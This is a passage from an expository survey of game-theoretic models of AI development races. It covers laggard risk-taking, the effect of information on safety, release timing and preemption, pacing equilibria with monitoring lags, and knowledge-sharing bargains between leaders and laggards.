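Chang Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* also examines how an organiser with a fixed budget should divide the prize to get the fastest success. The laggard can now finish too, but at a lower rate than the leader. Suppose the leader's rate is 30 percent a year, the laggard's is 10 percent, and competing costs each of them 1 a year. Their combined rate is 40 percent, so if each gets half of the budget $B$ when one finishes, each expects $0.2B$ a year. This covers the cost if $B$ is greater than 5. The best division is then almost equal, with slightly more for the winner, because it keeps both contestants in until one finishes. If $B$ is below 5, no division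 can keep both in that long, and winner-takes-all keeps the laggard in longest.

Winner-takes-all prizes are therefore best only when the budget is small. But the organiser wants to keep the laggard in the race because that speeds up development. A government worried about a dangerous technology might not want faster development, or a laggard that stays in the race by taking risks.

In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson likewise find that patient players play safe when well ahead and take risks when well behind. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), the laggard chooses a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's, and copying the leader wouldn't help it catch up. Neither choice would endanger anyone else if the laggard risked only its own money. The gamble becomes dangerous when the less predictable option is also the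 one that can cause a disaster, as it is for the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

A laggard is likely to be most dangerous when it is too far behind to win by being careful but close enough that a gamble could work. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where a laggard is about to give up, although they haven't modelled a race that ends that way. In a laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), being ahead tended to reduce unsafe choices, while falling behind maintained the incentive to make them.

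### What if nobody knows who is ahead?

In the models so far, every player knows its position. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their model has one period, so it isolates the effect of information but leaves out the possibility of catching up.

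Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the setting of Armstrong and colleagues, with two states, but add luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its level of safety, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A state's chance of winning follows the logit formula from the two-period example, with $m$ as the decisiveness of the race. At $m = 6$, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

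Greater decisiveness ($m$) always increases the risk when states know nobody's capability or only their own, unless there is no risk. When everyone's capability is public, a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck, though the risk can fall slightly as $m$ becomes very high.

Two states that know they are level show why decisiveness matters so much. If one cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $m\varepsilon/4$. Weighing this against the extra risk, as in the race of Armstrong and colleagues, gives a safety level of

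$$s = \frac{2}{m\,e},$$

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37 at $m = 6$ and 0.74 at $m = 3$, and take no risk at all once $m$ is below about 2.2. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains them less, and they quickly become more careful.

When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states. A weak state doesn't know whether its rival is strong or equally weak, so it cuts corners in case the race is close. If capabilities were public, a weak state facing a strong one would see that cutting corners could hardly help. As decisiveness falls, a weak state becomes more careful only slowly, and it wins more often by luck.

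So whether publishing capabilities adds danger overall depends on how decisive the race is. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when $m$ is above 6 and safer when $m$ is below 6.

The reversal comes from dropping Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins. But one part of their result about information still holds: states are never safer when they know their own capability than when they know nobody's. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners will help it catch up or put at risk a race it would have won anyway.

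The danger also grows when the loser's technology matters. Suppose the overall chance of success depends equally on the winner's safety and the loser's. If no state knows any state's capability, including its own, and enmity is 0.9, each state chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted. This holds as long as the state would choose less than full safety in both cases.

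Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the model to the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the real numbers, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu et al. argue that if the Soviet Union had openly shown a large lead, the United States might have held back. But the United States also sped up after the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, which they attribute to the two countries being close in that race. The model can thus account for a speed-up after either secrecy or publicity, depending on how large one takes the gap to be. Nobody has measured how decisive these races were either, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't really test it.

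In a longer race, information also lets rivals respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that slower information leads firms to push the technology further into danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a similar delay, in which rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only when it deploys them.

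## When do rivals release a technology that may be unsafe?

A firm with a working but possibly unsafe product can release it now or keep testing. More testing makes the release safer, but a rival may release first. In models of this decision, a firm mainly chooses when to release.

Suppose releasing a product costs 1. There is an even chance that the product is safe and earns 3, and otherwise it earns nothing. A firm that releases now expects a profit of 0.5. Another year of tests would show whether the product is safe, and the firm would then release it only if it was. Waiting gives an expected profit of 1 next year, which is worth 0.9 today at a discount factor of 0.9. However, if the chance that a rival releases first and takes the whole market exceeds 44 percent, the firm does better to release now.

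That chance depends in turn on what the rival expects this firm to do. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, illustrates the consequences with an example. After $t$ years of work, a product has quality $1 - e^{-t}$, which rises quickly and then levels off. The first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and the second gets 30 percent. A firm earns its product's quality times its market share, discounted at 10 percent a year.

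A firm without a rival would release after 2.40 years, at a quality of 0.91. With two firms, the second to release no longer has a rival to beat, so it also waits until 2.40 years, and it earns 0.215. A firm that releases first at 0.38 years, at a quality of 0.32, earns the same amount, and from then on releasing first is better than releasing second. So if one firm plans to release after 2.40 years, its rival gains by releasing a day earlier. The firm that planned to wait then gains by releasing a day before that, and so on back to 0.38 years. Each firm ends up with 0.215, though each would have earned 0.358 if both had waited until 2.40 years and split the market.

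Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes moving first and moving second equally valuable, though this does not hold in general with more firms. They also found that if moving first brings only a small gain, both firms can adopt late, at the date best for them jointly. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms investing in a growing market with no risk of disaster. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to wait until the socially best date.

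### The suicide region

In these examples, the most that a firm can lose by going second is the market. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who would also share any disaster. They compete to release AGI, whose value $v$ changes at random over time. The chance that a release is safe rises with the time $\tau$ spent on safety research:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

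Here $\lambda$ is the speed of safety learning. At 0.2 a year, a release has a 63 percent chance of being safe after five years and an 86 percent chance after ten. The first release costs the leader $c$ and ends the game. If $b$ is the follower's share of the prize, the payoffs are

$$U_{\text{lead}} = (1-b)\,s\,v - (1-s)\,d - c, \qquad U_{\text{follow}} = b\,s\,v - (1-s)\,d.$$

The expected loss from a disaster, $(1-s)d$, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. If the winner takes everything ($b = 0$), leading is better than following once $v$ exceeds $c/s$, but the leader expects a net gain only once $v$ exceeds $[c + (1-s)d]/s$. Between these two values, a range Tan calls the suicide region, a player releases the technology even though it expects a net loss.

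The two thresholds don't depend on how $v$ moves, so this example holds it at 2, with $c = 1$, $d = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Leading becomes better than following after 3.5 years, when a release has a 50 percent chance of being safe, but it becomes profitable only after 12.4 years, when that chance reaches 92 percent. If a rival releases after eight years, the leader's expected payoff is $-1.4$ and the follower's is $-2.0$. If the disaster is ten times as bad, release becomes profitable only after 23 years, but leading still becomes better than following after 3.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without delaying the release.

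Tan doesn't work out the players' payoffs if neither releases. After eight years, both would rather hold off and lose nothing than lead with an expected payoff of $-1.4$, so either would hold off if it could rely on its rival to do so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon make a similar point in a 2025 RAND paper. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that players take the rival's speed as given.

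The backward reasoning from the earlier example partly supports this reply. Both players know that releasing the technology will be profitable after 12.4 years, and each wants to release it just before the other. A release also ends the game, so the rival can't punish it. But if the chance of safety levelled off below 92 percent, release would never become profitable, and waiting forever would also be an equilibrium.

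### What if safety learning or the players differ?

In Tan's model, safety research advances at a speed that no player controls. Racing players release the technology as soon as $s$ reaches $c/v$, so the chance of disaster is $1 - c/v$ (50 percent in the example), however fast researchers learn. If they learned twice as fast, the players would release after 1.7 years instead of 3.5, at the same risk. As in the two-period example with ratio-based winning chances, releasing earlier completely offsets the improvement in safety.

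Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of $d$. The players might instead learn from it that safety research is slower than they thought. They would then release later, but still at a 50 percent risk.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival would release at the same moment, with the same chance of safety. If the players can release only in alternate months, a player that lets its rival go first gains another month of safety research, which is worth more when the disaster is worse. The first release therefore comes later when the disaster is worse, after about 3.9 years at $d = 10$, 6.5 years at $d = 100$ and 14.6 years at $d = 1{,}000$. All three dates are still in the suicide region.

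A player may also think its own release would be safer than its rival's. If it puts the probability of a safe release at 0.8 for itself and 0.7 for its rival, it expects leading to reduce the risk of disaster for everyone, including itself. At $d = 10$, leading is better than following by 1.6, compared with 0.6 if both releases were equally safe. At $d = 100$, the advantage grows to 10.6. Tan calls this added incentive a saviour premium, and it leads the players who most fear a disaster to release earliest.

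A player that thinks its rival is safer by the same margin expects $-2.6$ from leading and $-2$ from following at $d = 10$, so it lets the rival go first. If both judge their safety correctly, only the safer one has this extra reason to hurry. The premium is most dangerous when each player wrongly believes it is the safer one.

To discourage early release, Tan proposes that the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it releases an unsafe system, or that the players share the prize. To delay release until the two players together expect to gain from it, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help. If the players share the prize instead, the follower would need to receive 40 percent of it when $s = 0.8$ and $d = 10$, and at an equal split neither player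 has any reason to go first.

### Waiting for a rival to try first

In Tan's model, the first release ends the game, so nobody learns from it. In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, a disaster is costly but survivable, and everyone sees whether a released product was safe. A safe product that has the whole market earns 1 per period. An unsafe product causes a disaster in the period it is released, after which the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

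A firm that doesn't release in the first period can test its product privately. The test never gives a false alarm but may miss a danger. If a firm releases a safe product early and its rival enters later, the early firm keeps more than half the market.

Suppose each product has a 70 percent chance of being unsafe, a disaster costs the firm 0.5, and a firm that releases first keeps 75 percent of the market. The tests are perfect and both periods count equally. An early release then loses 0.05 on average in the first period and reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. Two firms acting together would test first. Whether competitors do so depends on how closely their products' risks are correlated. At a correlation of 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 either both products are safe or both are unsafe. The table gives each firm's expected payoff.

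| Correlation | Both release early | Both test first | Releases early alone | Tests while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.255 | 0.228 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

When the risks are independent, each firm does better by testing, whatever its rival does. When they are perfectly correlated, each does better by releasing early, although both would earn more if both tested. A head start is valuable only if the rival's product is also safe, since otherwise the firm would not have to share the market later anyway. The chance that both products are safe is 9 percent when the risks are independent (first row) and 30 percent when they are perfectly correlated (last row). AI developers' risks may be correlated because, as Choi and colleagues note, many AI systems are adapted from the same few models.

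At a correlation of 0.5, each firm does best by doing what its rival does. When both release early, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by fear of missing out. This race depends partly on their assumption that firms that release together split the cost of a disaster as well as the market, which makes an early release less risky for each.

The opposite problem can arise when tests are imperfect. If the correlation is still 1, but the test misses one unsafe product in ten and the first firm keeps only 55 percent of the market, each firm expects 0.125 if both release early and 0.117 if both test first. Both are therefore better off if both release early. But a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 0.135, because the rival's experience shows for certain whether its own product is safe. A firm that releases early alone expects only 0.115. Each firm therefore waits in the hope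 of learning from its rival's release, and neither releases early.

The firms would be better off with more entry, but the public might not be. In this example, early release benefits society only if the total harm from a disaster is less than about 53 percent of a safe product's value to firms and consumers in one period. If the harm is greater, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public because they test their products before release.

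Choi and colleagues also study imperfect tests and partial correlation, assuming that a disaster costs the firm one period's profit. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises above 50 percent, competition tends to cause premature release at first, then too little entry. Above about 73 percent, neither firm releases early, whether or not they compete. Higher correlation makes premature release more likely where that is the problem. It also usually worsens the shortage of entry where there is one, because a firm can learn more from its rival.

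### Standards, delays and pledges

Qi compares several ways a government could slow a race to release. In the example with two firms, a release causes public harm of $(1 - q)^2$, where $q$ is the product's quality. The competing firms release after 0.38 years, but the best release date, counting this harm, is after 2.64 years. A lone firm that ignored the harm would release after 2.40 years, so most of the gap comes from preemption. This result assumes that a better product is always safer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, higher performance usually makes a system harder to make safe.

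A minimum standard works best in Qi's model. If the government bans release below a quality of 0.93, neither firm can release before 2.64 years. By then neither would gain from waiting longer, so both release at the best date. A tax equal to the public harm moves the release only to 0.78 years, because firms still gain from going first. However, a minimum standard requires the regulator to measure quality, and Qi notes that work on technical standards for the EU's AI Act has been repeatedly delayed.

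Qi claims that a mandatory delay lowers the quality of released products. Under this rule, each firm must announce that its product is ready and then wait for a review, during which it can't change the product. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait. With a wait of 0.19 years, they would still release after 0.38 years, but at a quality of 0.17 instead of 0.32.

This doesn't follow from the payoffs in the paper. The wait reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same factor, so going first becomes attractive at the same point in development as before. The firms would announce after 0.38 years and release a product of the same quality 0.19 years later. If they could keep working during the wait, they would announce earlier, but the product's quality would still be the same.

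A delay can lower quality if the firm has to meet a fixed release date. A firm that has to launch at a trade fair, for example, or before a foreign rival that the rule doesn't cover, would have to submit its product earlier, with less work done. Qi also accepts that a delay could help if firms are allowed to improve their products during the review.

Voluntary pledges to wait work in Qi's model if they are binding and visible. If both firms pledge to wait 2.40 years, society does almost as well as under the best standard. But each firm has a reason to let only its rival pledge, since it could then release just before 2.40 years and earn 0.50 instead of 0.36.

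Even a one-sided pledge would achieve most of the benefit in this example. The firm that made it would earn 0.215, the same as in the race, and its rival would no longer have a reason to hurry. This works only with two firms, since a third would give the rival someone else to race. A third firm also brings the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.17 years by Qi's formula, assuming the first firm to release still gets 70 percent of the market.

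Qi cites two recent events to support the model, but neither is strong evidence. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures lagged behind. That fits the prediction that pledges fail under competition, but it is one company's decision and could have other causes. Qi also predicts that rivals release simultaneously, and four developers released leading AI models in November 2025. But the model's payoffs contradict this prediction, because two firms that released together after 0.38 years would earn 0.153 each, and either could earn 0.215 by waiting.

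### Haste or patience?

How long a lead lasts affects release decisions in all of these models. In the example where both firms wait to learn from each other, raising the first firm's share of the later market from 55 to 60 percent makes both release early.

The other main condition is how a rival's release affects a firm that waits. If a disaster would ruin both, as in Tan's model, waiting doesn't protect a firm from its rival's mistakes, so it may as well try to win. If the disaster is survivable and mostly hurts the firm that caused it, the firm that waits learns from its rival's failure. Rivals are therefore more likely to wait when a product's failures are limited and visible than when a technology's first serious failure could ruin them all.

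## Can rivals hold each other to a safe pace?

A firm may hold back today because it expects that racing would lead its rival to race tomorrow. Economists call the harshest threat of this kind a grim trigger, under which both firms hold back until one races, and then both race forever. ShallowMind and ClosedAI used this threat in the repeated game described earlier, where it kept both from racing at any discount factor of at least two thirds.

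In that game, a disaster wiped out one period's payoffs and the companies carried on. Suppose instead that a disaster ends the game. A company that takes a risk alone still earns 1.5 on average this period, but has only a 50% chance of reaching the next. Once both take risks, their chance of surviving each period is 25%. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worth about 1.9, compared with 8.25 in the original game, while staying safe is still worth 10. The trigger deters cheating at any discount factor of at least 0.4. At 0.5 or above, each company would stay safe even if its rival never punished it, because a gamble puts its own future at risk.

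The risk of a disaster that ends the game can also weaken restraint, if neither company can control that risk. Adding a 30 percent chance of such a disaster in each period of the original game makes a discount factor of 0.9 work like one of 0.63, which is below two thirds, so the trigger fails. When racing is dangerous, a company may also doubt its rival's threat to race, because the rival would endanger itself by carrying it out.

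### Adjustable speeds and a moving threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines these effects in a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past progress. Both firms are in danger when the capability frontier is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

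Development costs nothing. Until a disaster, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability earns about 22 percent more, and its rival earns about 10 percent less. If both add 0.1, each earns about 11 percent more. The firms count only their lost profits as harm from a disaster.

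Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed $g$ forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$. If both race, profits grow at the rate $\alpha-\beta$ until a disaster. With a discount rate of $r$ and a constant hazard $\lambda$, the two options are worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

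per unit of current profit. At $r = 3$, $g = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345.

The hazard usually rises during a race, so the paper defines an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it actually is:

$$\lambda^{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{R} - (r - \alpha + \beta).$$

For example, suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 with each unit of distance from the threshold. Racing firms move away from the threshold at a speed of 0.5, so their hazard rises by about 3.2 per unit of time. The effective hazard is again 0.9. It is an average of the hazards along the race, with less weight on later ones because the firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

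### Two cutoffs

Racing is worth more than pacing to both firms when

$$\lambda^{\mathrm{eff}} < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side, 0.5 in the example, is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the safe pace. Below this cutoff, no threat can keep the firms at the safe pace forever, because either can race alone. Since its rival can't go any faster, the firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

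The other cutoff concerns whether a firm would slow down alone. If the firms are level and the rival always races, slowing down is pointless because the rival sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. A leader can reduce the danger. If it is on the threshold and so far ahead that its rival will never catch up, pacing avoids all risk but lowers the growth rate of its profit from $\alpha - \beta$ to $g\alpha - \beta$. It therefore prefers to race if the effective hazard is below the difference, $(1-g)\alpha$. In the example this cutoff is 1, which is higher than the first because a firm that slows alone doesn't benefit from its rival slowing too.

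The paper proves that these two comparisons divide the possibilities as follows:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing is one, and none keeps level firms on the threshold forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing both are |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing is one, and always racing is not |

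Above the upper cutoff, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing down briefly, even if its rival never slows. Other dangerous equilibria may still exist.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But pacing and racing are both equilibria, and a firm that expects its rival to race cannot get the better outcome alone. The firms have a coordination problem, as the two friends did with their coffee shops.

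These cutoffs are high. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept to the safe pace. Profit-maximizing firms can then sustain pacing only if the effective hazard of racing is at least 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year they race, although outsiders might consider that risk appalling. Firms could sustain pacing at lower hazards if they also cared about the harm a disaster does to other people.

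### Would a leader let its rival catch up?

In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it has caught up, which adds no danger because the leader sets the frontier. The leader has to decide whether to let the follower catch up.

Whether a leader slows down can depend on what it expects its rival to do after drawing level. For example, if a leader on the threshold has a lead of 0.1 at an effective hazard of 0.9 and slows to the safe pace, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's current profit if both then keep to the safe pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so the leader slows down in the first case but not in the second.

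A large lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader must wait longer before its rival slows as well. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that a leader on the threshold slows only if its lead is below about 0.29, and otherwise races forever. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead.

If the firms start above the threshold, they have to pause completely until safety catches up, and during the pause they face the hazard without any growth in profits. At the same constant hazard, two level firms will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If the wait is longer, they race forever, although they could have kept to the safe pace if they had started on the threshold. So firms that could have restrained each other early in a race may be unable to do so later. When the hazard rises gradually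 with distance, a leader slightly above the threshold may also race a little further before it pauses.

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is the obstacle instead. The leader doesn't lose its lead by pausing, and self-interest alone can make both states stop. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice, with the other numbers as in the earlier example. If the harm from a catastrophe is twice the value of the prize, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard stops racing only when the harm is about 3.7 times the value of the prize.

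### What do threats based on the past add?

Unlike the Markov strategies discussed so far, grim triggers depend on the past. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that they can support pacing under many other profit formulas. If the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when, at every point, each firm would rather continue pacing than start a joint race.

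This condition does not require a minimum discount factor, unlike the one in the game between ShallowMind and ClosedAI. In that game, a company that cheats has a full period's advantage before its rival can respond. In continuous time, the rival speeds up at once, so the cheater gets only the payoff from the joint race.

The limit on the hazard keeps the threat credible, because a firm might prefer not to carry out the punishment if racing were more dangerous. But when the effective hazard is above that limit, the pacing equilibrium exists without the trigger. With the exponential profit formula, the trigger doesn't help at low hazards either, because it sustains pacing only above the same lower cutoff as before.

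Memory can also support cooperation that is less safe than pacing. If the firms discount the future little enough, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each firm's profit grows quickly during its own turn, and any departure from the pattern sets off a permanent race. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but they go above the threshold and accept some risk of disaster. Taking turns requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to less than $\alpha$, so it can't happen in the running example, where the discount rate alone is 3 and $\alpha$ is 2.

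The paper also derives results that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever threats the firms make. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily, two firms that are level on the threshold always race forever. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, "heavily" means that the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5.

There is also a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date in equilibrium. Suppose that a firm on the threshold pauses for a moment. Its rival could respond by keeping to the safe pace for a while, so in equilibrium the rival must earn at least what that would bring. But a disaster would hit both firms, so the rival can't protect its own profits without also protecting the firm that paused. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. The firms can count on that minimum at later dates too,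 which raises it at earlier ones. If disaster were too likely, the firms couldn't both earn their minimum, so the path couldn't be an equilibrium. The proof requires that safety advance at more than half of full speed and that $r$ exceed $\alpha$. The running example just misses the first requirement, because its $g$ is exactly one half.

### Faster safety research and patience

In several earlier models, firms responded to better safety research by racing harder. In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because pacing firms can move faster and give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit formula, racing is the only equilibrium when $g$ is below 0.1. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when $g$ is between 0.1 and 0.55. Above 0.55, always racing is not an equilibrium.

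Faster safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises with distance past it, firms that race only slightly faster than safety advances stay close to the threshold for a long time. Racing then gains them little but adds little danger. By the paper's formulas, always racing in the example remains an equilibrium at any safety speed below 1, as long as each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard.

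Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect either cutoff, because racing then trades the same extra growth for the same extra hazard at every date.

### How long can a firm hide its progress?

These results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. The paper therefore adds a deployment lag $L$. A firm deploys a new model $L$ units of time after developing it. Until then, the model brings no profit and creates no danger, and the rival cannot see how capable it is.

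Suppose that both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for $L$ units of time, sees the first sign of cheating, and then races forever. By then the cheat has built up a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps, because both firms now move at full speed. At a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-2.4L}}{2.4} + \frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

The first term covers the time when the cheat's new models are on the market but its rival's models still reflect the slower pace. The second covers the open race that follows. The numbers 2.4 and 2.9 are the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the cheat's profit growth in each phase.

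Without a lag, $B$ is 0.345, the value of an ordinary race. It rises with $L$ and reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when $L$ is about 0.61. Pacing is an equilibrium only up to that lag, because beyond it each firm would rather cheat. At that lag, a firm that cheats gets a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profits about 36 percent higher than if its rival had the same capability.

The tolerable lag depends strongly on the hazard:

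| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Transparency matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival could never detect cheating. Below 0.5, it would race even if its rival would find out immediately.

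Patience matters again once there is a lag, because cheating brings gains first and losses later. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest lag from 0.61 to 0.98.

The number of years these figures represent depends on the choice of time scale. If firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, one unit of time is 30 years, so the limit of 0.61 is about 18 years. But on that scale, a firm's own progress at full speed would raise its profit by only about 7 percent a year. If all the rates were ten times as high, the limit would be under two years.

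The result also depends on the assumption that only deployed models are dangerous. If a hidden model could also cause a disaster, the cheat would face the danger sooner, but its rival would be exposed to a risk it couldn't see.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and slow monitoring can make endless racing self-enforcing. Faster monitoring is only partly helpful in this model because it also encourages a firm to wait until it has seen its rival stop.

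The tolerable lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* stays the same however long the firms have been pacing, but it shrinks over time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between two countries. The countries' computing power keeps growing while they hold back, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster than it could have at the beginning. Its rival then has less time to react, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed, and deterring cheating takes more monitoring. If monitoring comes to cost more than one of the countries gains from the agreement, voluntary restraint breaks down. Countries that are more alike have less time to react from the start.

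Firms can shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. The pacing equilibrium doesn't require a contract, because each firm only has to respond to what it sees. In the United States, antitrust law might treat a written agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### Can a leader pay its rival to stay out?

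In the pacing equilibrium, a leader gives up its lead, whereas Stafford and Trager study a bargain that lets the leader stay ahead. Two states do research that yields useful discoveries along the way and may produce a transformative breakthrough. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. Research can also cause failures that hurt both states, but a failure doesn't end the game.

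Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. The bargain again relies on a grim trigger, in which both return to an ordinary race if the laggard starts its own research or the leader stops sharing.

The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, since one state does research instead of two and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested.

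In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs a state 1 per period and produces a discovery 40 percent of the time. Each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. The bargain works when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries and accept a race. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

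Lower stakes can make the bargain impossible. If the defeated side loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain however far behind it was, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer it.

The gap doesn't always have to be in a middle range. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stops doing research even if the leader shares nothing. When ordinary discoveries are worth somewhat more and failures are very harmful, the leader will share with a very distant laggard just to avoid the failures the laggard would cause. When ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, both states do research whatever the gap.

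Paying the laggard money not to race can fail where sharing knowledge works. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments can fail because the leader keeps making discoveries, and once the gap is so large that the laggard would give up even without being paid, the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and would rather start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, so it has no reason to begin paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. If discoveries are rare, though, the payments last long enough for a money deal to work, and in some cases it works where sharing knowledge doesn't.

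The bargain can also survive poor monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, it still has to pay for it, and any failure it causes would reveal the cheating. Cheating may therefore not be worth it if the breakthrough is probably far off. If the leader can hide its discoveries instead, the states can agree that it will share one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. Such a deal may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

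Unlike pacing, this bargain doesn't slow the leader down. It removes one source of failures and may give the leader more time to be careful, but Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety. They also assume that the breakthrough itself carries no risk of disaster. If reaching the breakthrough were the main danger, the bargain would reduce the risk only if the leader used its secure position to take more care.

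Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the idea that leaders make concessions to laggards that are close enough to be a threat.

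About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but it is hard to tell how much sharing civilian nuclear technology contributed to this. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Many countries had security guarantees from a nuclear power, which gave them another reason not to build a bomb.

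## How do imitating developers, people and language models play repeated races?

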